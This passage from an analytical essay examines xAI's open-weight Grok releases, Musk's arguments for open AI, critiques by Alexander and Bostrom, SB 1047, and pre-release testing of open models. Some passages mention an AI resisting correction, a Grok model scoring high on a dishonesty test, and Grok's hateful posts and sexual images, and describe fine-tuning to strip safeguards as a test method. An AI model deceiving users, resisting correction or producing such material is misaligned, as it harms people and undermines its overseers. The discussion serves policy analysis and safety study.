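Other companies have made different choices. According to Willison (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3, a new model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and did so within the month, though he objects to that model's licence too. Axios reported that Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, in the same week of August 2026 as Grok 4.6. OpenAI took a similar approach with gpt-oss, whose larger version can run on a single 80 GB GPU. A small current model is more useful to most people than a huge old one, but it reveals less about the systems the public has been using. xAI has published a former flagship, which OpenAI never did with GPT-3 or GPT-4.

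That counts in Musk's favour when critics call him a hypocrite. Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* notes that he attacked OpenAI in May 2025 as a "for‑profit company that is closed source", and calls the criticism ironic, or at least hollow, given the Grok 2.5 licence. Piedmont Exedra reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued something similar at trial and also brought up his February 2025 attempt to buy OpenAI's assets with several for-profit investors.

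Musk has a reasonable legal defense. xAI did not raise donations as a charity or tell the tax authority that it would share its software, so it can keep a model private without betraying donors. That defends him against a charge of breach of trust, but not much against a charge of hypocrisy, because he presents closed AI as wrong in itself and not only as a broken contract. In his complaint against OpenAI, he accepted safety as a reason for secrecy but rejected commercial advantage. Holding each model back until paying customers have moved to its successor looks much more like protecting a commercial advantage. When he promised in August 2025 to open-source Grok 3, he gave a date and attached no safety condition.

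In November 2026 Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, publicly called for xAI to open Grok. He has a business interest, since his company depends on people sharing models. But Musk had already offered most of what he asked for. Musk has twice agreed to open Grok 3, and the model is now so far behind Grok 4.7 that xAI would give up very little by publishing it.

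## How Musk weighs openness against misuse

Musk has warned about dangerous AI for more than a decade, and he first presented openness as a protection against it. He reasoned that if one company controlled the most powerful AI, nobody could stop it, whereas giving everyone AI would keep anyone from having too much power. This argument works for only some dangers, and by 2023 Musk sounded unsure how widely it applied.

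### The case for many AIs

Musk's argument starts from a fear that one company, particularly Google, would monopolize AI. Google owned DeepMind and, by Musk's account, employed about two-thirds of the world's AI researchers when he helped start OpenAI. He told Lex Fridman in November 2023 that Google's co-founder Larry Page "did not care about safety" and had called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. In a February 2016 email to Brockman, Musk wrote that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April, after hearing that Mark Zuckerberg had called his fears "hysterical", he wrote that it was wise to be cautious and ensure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI.

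Musk assumes that if many people have AI, they can restrain the few who abuse it. In December 2015 he told the journalist Steven Levy that "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to give it to as many people as possible. Bostrom quotes this remark in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil. Musk called this an excellent question that the founders had debated "quite a bit", but left Altman to answer it. Altman said that most people are good and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single, vastly stronger AI that went wrong. The following March, Brockman drafted a similar answer for Wired, adding that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers", and Musk approved it.

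Musk has also argued that people can inspect open models. In a November 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, he said he leaned slightly towards open models because with them "at least you can see what's going on". He took most of this back in the same answer, calling a model's weights "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers", according to Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?*. He was right to do so, because although researchers can test a downloaded model as much as they like and measure what happens inside it, which is valuable, they cannot predict what it will do by reading the file. Inspection also doesn't stop somebody who already knows what the model can do from using it for harm.

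### The careless builder

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to the Levy interview within a week in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the essay that prompted the exchange in which Musk wrote "Yup". Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain, because anyone who could control a superintelligent AI would already have solved the hardest problem. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins unless Dr. Good has a long lead. Dr. Good might get one if the best researchers share his worries and join him. But if he publishes his work as he goes, he lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

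The argument assumes that AI will improve very suddenly, in what is called a hard takeoff, and that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. For the first assumption, Alexander drew on evolution, which by his reckoning took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, while hominids took only tens of thousands more to build nuclear weapons. For the second, programs do what their instructions specify, which is often not what the programmer meant. Google can fix a map that sends drivers off a cliff, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist correction. If both assumptions hold, tests on a weak system reveal little about the strong one that soon follows. The balance Musk hoped for also never forms, because there is hardly any time in which many people each have a useful AI of their own.

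Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. Progress since 2015 has been fast but not sudden in his sense, because several companies have held the lead and downloadable models have followed some way behind. That favours Musk so far, but it does not show what will happen once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors.

Alexander also thought Musk exaggerated the danger of monopoly. He argued that competitors had overtaken Microsoft, and that governments can break up a company that grows too strong. A company could overpower a government before anyone reacted only if its AI improved very suddenly, and then openness would not help. This is a good answer to Musk's fear of Google, but it assumes that the government is neither the monopolist nor its ally. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers disagreed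 about openness and called the fear of concentrated power justified.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who campaigned for open-source AI, answered Alexander in March 2016 in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would depend on the scale of its computing resources, which suggests that Dr. Amoral could not build one just by downloading the plans. Musk made a similar point to Fridman, saying that nobody could run AGI on a PC in the basement, "at least not yet", and that training Grok had taken 8,000 Nvidia A100 chips. This is a fair reply to Alexander, who was writing about published research. It is much weaker for published weights, because the developer has already done the training. Dr. Amoral then needs only enough hardware to run the model, which for Grok 2.5 means eight GPUs.

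### When many cannot check one

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, extended the race argument. If making a finished AI safe takes another six months, a laboratory with a year's lead can do that work and still be ahead, but one whose rivals have the same code risks being overtaken. The same problem arises if safety measures make the AI run a hundred times slower. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the safeguards.

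Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all build on the same open code, their systems may share a flaw and fail in the same way. Even a stable balance among AIs might not benefit people. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to help other hominid species.

Bostrom's example of a microorganism is the most difficult for Musk to answer. In it, engineering an organism that devastates the natural environment becomes cheap, but protecting against it remains prohibitively expensive. Bostrom argued that the chance of avoiding a release would fall as more independent actors gained access to the technology. To illustrate, if each person with the means had one chance in a thousand of releasing the organism in a given year, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one release that year would be about 1% with ten such people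 and about 63% with a thousand. Most of the thousand may be decent and careful, but that does not help unless they can find the dangerous one in time or protect everybody else.

Musk's argument is weakest for a language model that could help someone make a human pathogen. Defenders would have the same model, which might help them design a vaccine quickly, but they would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of people, while the attacker would need to succeed only once. The argument is stronger for computer security, where defenders can use the same model to find a flaw first and one patch can protect millions of machines, although many owners install patches late. It is strongest for propaganda, because people with their own AI can check and answer false claims, and a single company with the only persuasive AI would be dangerous. The 2015 case for many AIs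 did not distinguish between these threats, but it supports much more strongly the release of a model that can write good political speeches than the release of one that can help with virology.

Bostrom expected openness to have mostly good near-term effects, agreed that it made monopoly less likely, and favoured sharing safety techniques. He also pointed out that computing power matters more when everyone has the same algorithms. That would benefit Musk, whose company owns some of the world's largest AI data centres.

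### Musk's qualifications

When Sunak asked about bad actors using open models, Musk replied that such models lagged behind closed ones by 6 to 12 months. He said AI was improving at least fivefold a year, so a model one year behind was five times worse, and "that might be an OK situation". But he said open models would eventually approach human-level intelligence and perhaps exceed it. "I don't quite know what to do about it," he said, adding that some amount of open source was probably inevitable. He told Fridman the same month that he generally favoured open-sourcing, perhaps after a six-month delay.

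A delay is a sensible compromise, but it protects people only if someone uses the time. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. The better model is usually hosted, so its maker can monitor it, and a criminal may still prefer an older model with downloadable weights. Six months might be plenty or far too short, depending on what the model can do.

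Musk came closer to a rule based on capabilities in August 2024, when he supported SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. He called it "a tough call" and cited the "risk to the public", according to Fortune (2024). The investor Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supported it. Musk said he was "just being consistent" with what he had been saying for 20 years, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024).

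The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. It did not ban open weights, but a developer could not make such a model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A campaign page for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said developers could open-source any model if they tested it and reasonably determined that it had no highly hazardous capabilities.

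Developers also had to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but they did not have to recall published weights. Before release, however, they had to test what others might later do to the model, including removing its safeguards. In practice, this made the bill harder on open releases. A company that published its weights had to show that the model was acceptably safe without the filters and the power to close accounts that a company hosting its own model could count as protections.

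Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. Musk's support for it is still the best evidence that he accepts limits on openness, because the limits would have applied to xAI's largest models as well as his competitors'.

### Testing a model before its weights are out

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a malicious user would and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared it with other open models and with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields, though gpt-oss may have been slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. OpenAI was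 testing its own product and wanted to release it, which gives outsiders some reason to treat the result with caution. The result is also more than a year old and doesn't cover the stronger open models released since.

Developers can also reduce the danger earlier, by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this when they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models lost no ability on unrelated tasks, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology over as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method works best against people who do not know where to find such information. xAI cannot apply it to Grok 3 without training the model again. The company disclosed nothing about the training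 data for its two published models, so outsiders cannot tell whether it filtered the data for either one.

xAI (2026) describes its current risk framework, in force since 30 June, as covering the "development, deployment, and release" of its frontier models. "Release" is broad enough to include both launching a hosted chatbot and publishing weights, but the two call for different tests. For a chatbot, xAI can measure how often the finished product misbehaves. For weights, it needs to know what the model can do after a stranger has retrained it.

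A limit on how a model behaves as shipped, however strict, does not show whether its weights are safe to publish. In August 2025, xAI published a safety framework that limited a model's dishonesty rate to 50% on a test called MASK. A week later it announced Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. xAI explained that the model was for programming and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. That explanation is weak even for a hosted model, and it would not justify publishing the weights, because strangers may use them for other purposes. By December the framework covered malicious use and loss of control, and in it xAI promised quantitative thresholds (xAI, 2025).

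Vague limits are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all the companies it examined below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and found that many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. xAI does badly even compared with its competitors. It fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. All three have already published model weights, though they are among the companies that most need a good test before release.

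### Grok's failures

Critics say that Musk is a poor spokesman for AI safety because of what Grok has done. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* lists racist posts, sexual images of adults who had not consented, and explicit images of children. At the trial in April 2026, Musk testified that the way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. His concern in court was the motives of the people who control AI, whereas in 2015 he had told Levy he worried about how few people would control it.

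When OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material, Musk replied that reading such things does not make a person racist or sexist. That is a reasonable defence of the training data, since a model has to recognise hateful text to refuse to write it, but it does not explain Grok's hateful posts. xAI had given a better explanation in July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler on X, when it apologised and blamed a change to code outside the language model that had made the chatbot echo users' extremist posts for 16 hours. In January 2026, during the outcry over sexualised images, X first limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

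Open weights would add little to the first of these harms, because anyone who wants a model that writes antisemitic text can already get one. xAI said the fault was not in the weights, and the posts did damage largely because they came from an official account on a large social network.

X was able to restrict its image tool, though it did so late, because the tool ran on the company's own servers. If xAI published the weights of a capable image generator, it could not impose such limits afterwards. Neither Grok-1 nor Grok 2.5 generates images, so xAI's releases so far have not created this problem. Still, the risk is a strong reason not to extend Musk's open-source promises to every Grok model.

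### Slowing down and opening up

Musk has also changed his tone on slowing AI down. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. When an interviewer from The Economist reminded him of it in July 2026, he said he was "just one of many signatures", according to a transcript by Cockatoo. The same month he proposed that rival labs review one another's frontier models before release, with government as a last resort, Fortune reported. In September he, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

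Reviewing a model before release fits well with open weights, since a reviewer's objection can't make a difference once the weights are published. A slowdown is harder to combine with open weights because it needs a small number of leading developers who can agree to wait and check that the others are waiting too. If one of them publishes a model close to the best, many more people can build on it, including people who never agreed to wait. Bostrom worries that the option to pause could be lost this way.

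Publishing only old weights mostly removes the conflict. xAI could hold back its next model and publish Grok 3 now without helping any serious competitor catch up. But Musk told Levy that people would be safe because they would all have AI powers, and publishing only old models does not give everyone those powers. It leaves the strongest systems with a handful of companies, including his own, which is the concentration of power he said he founded OpenAI to prevent.
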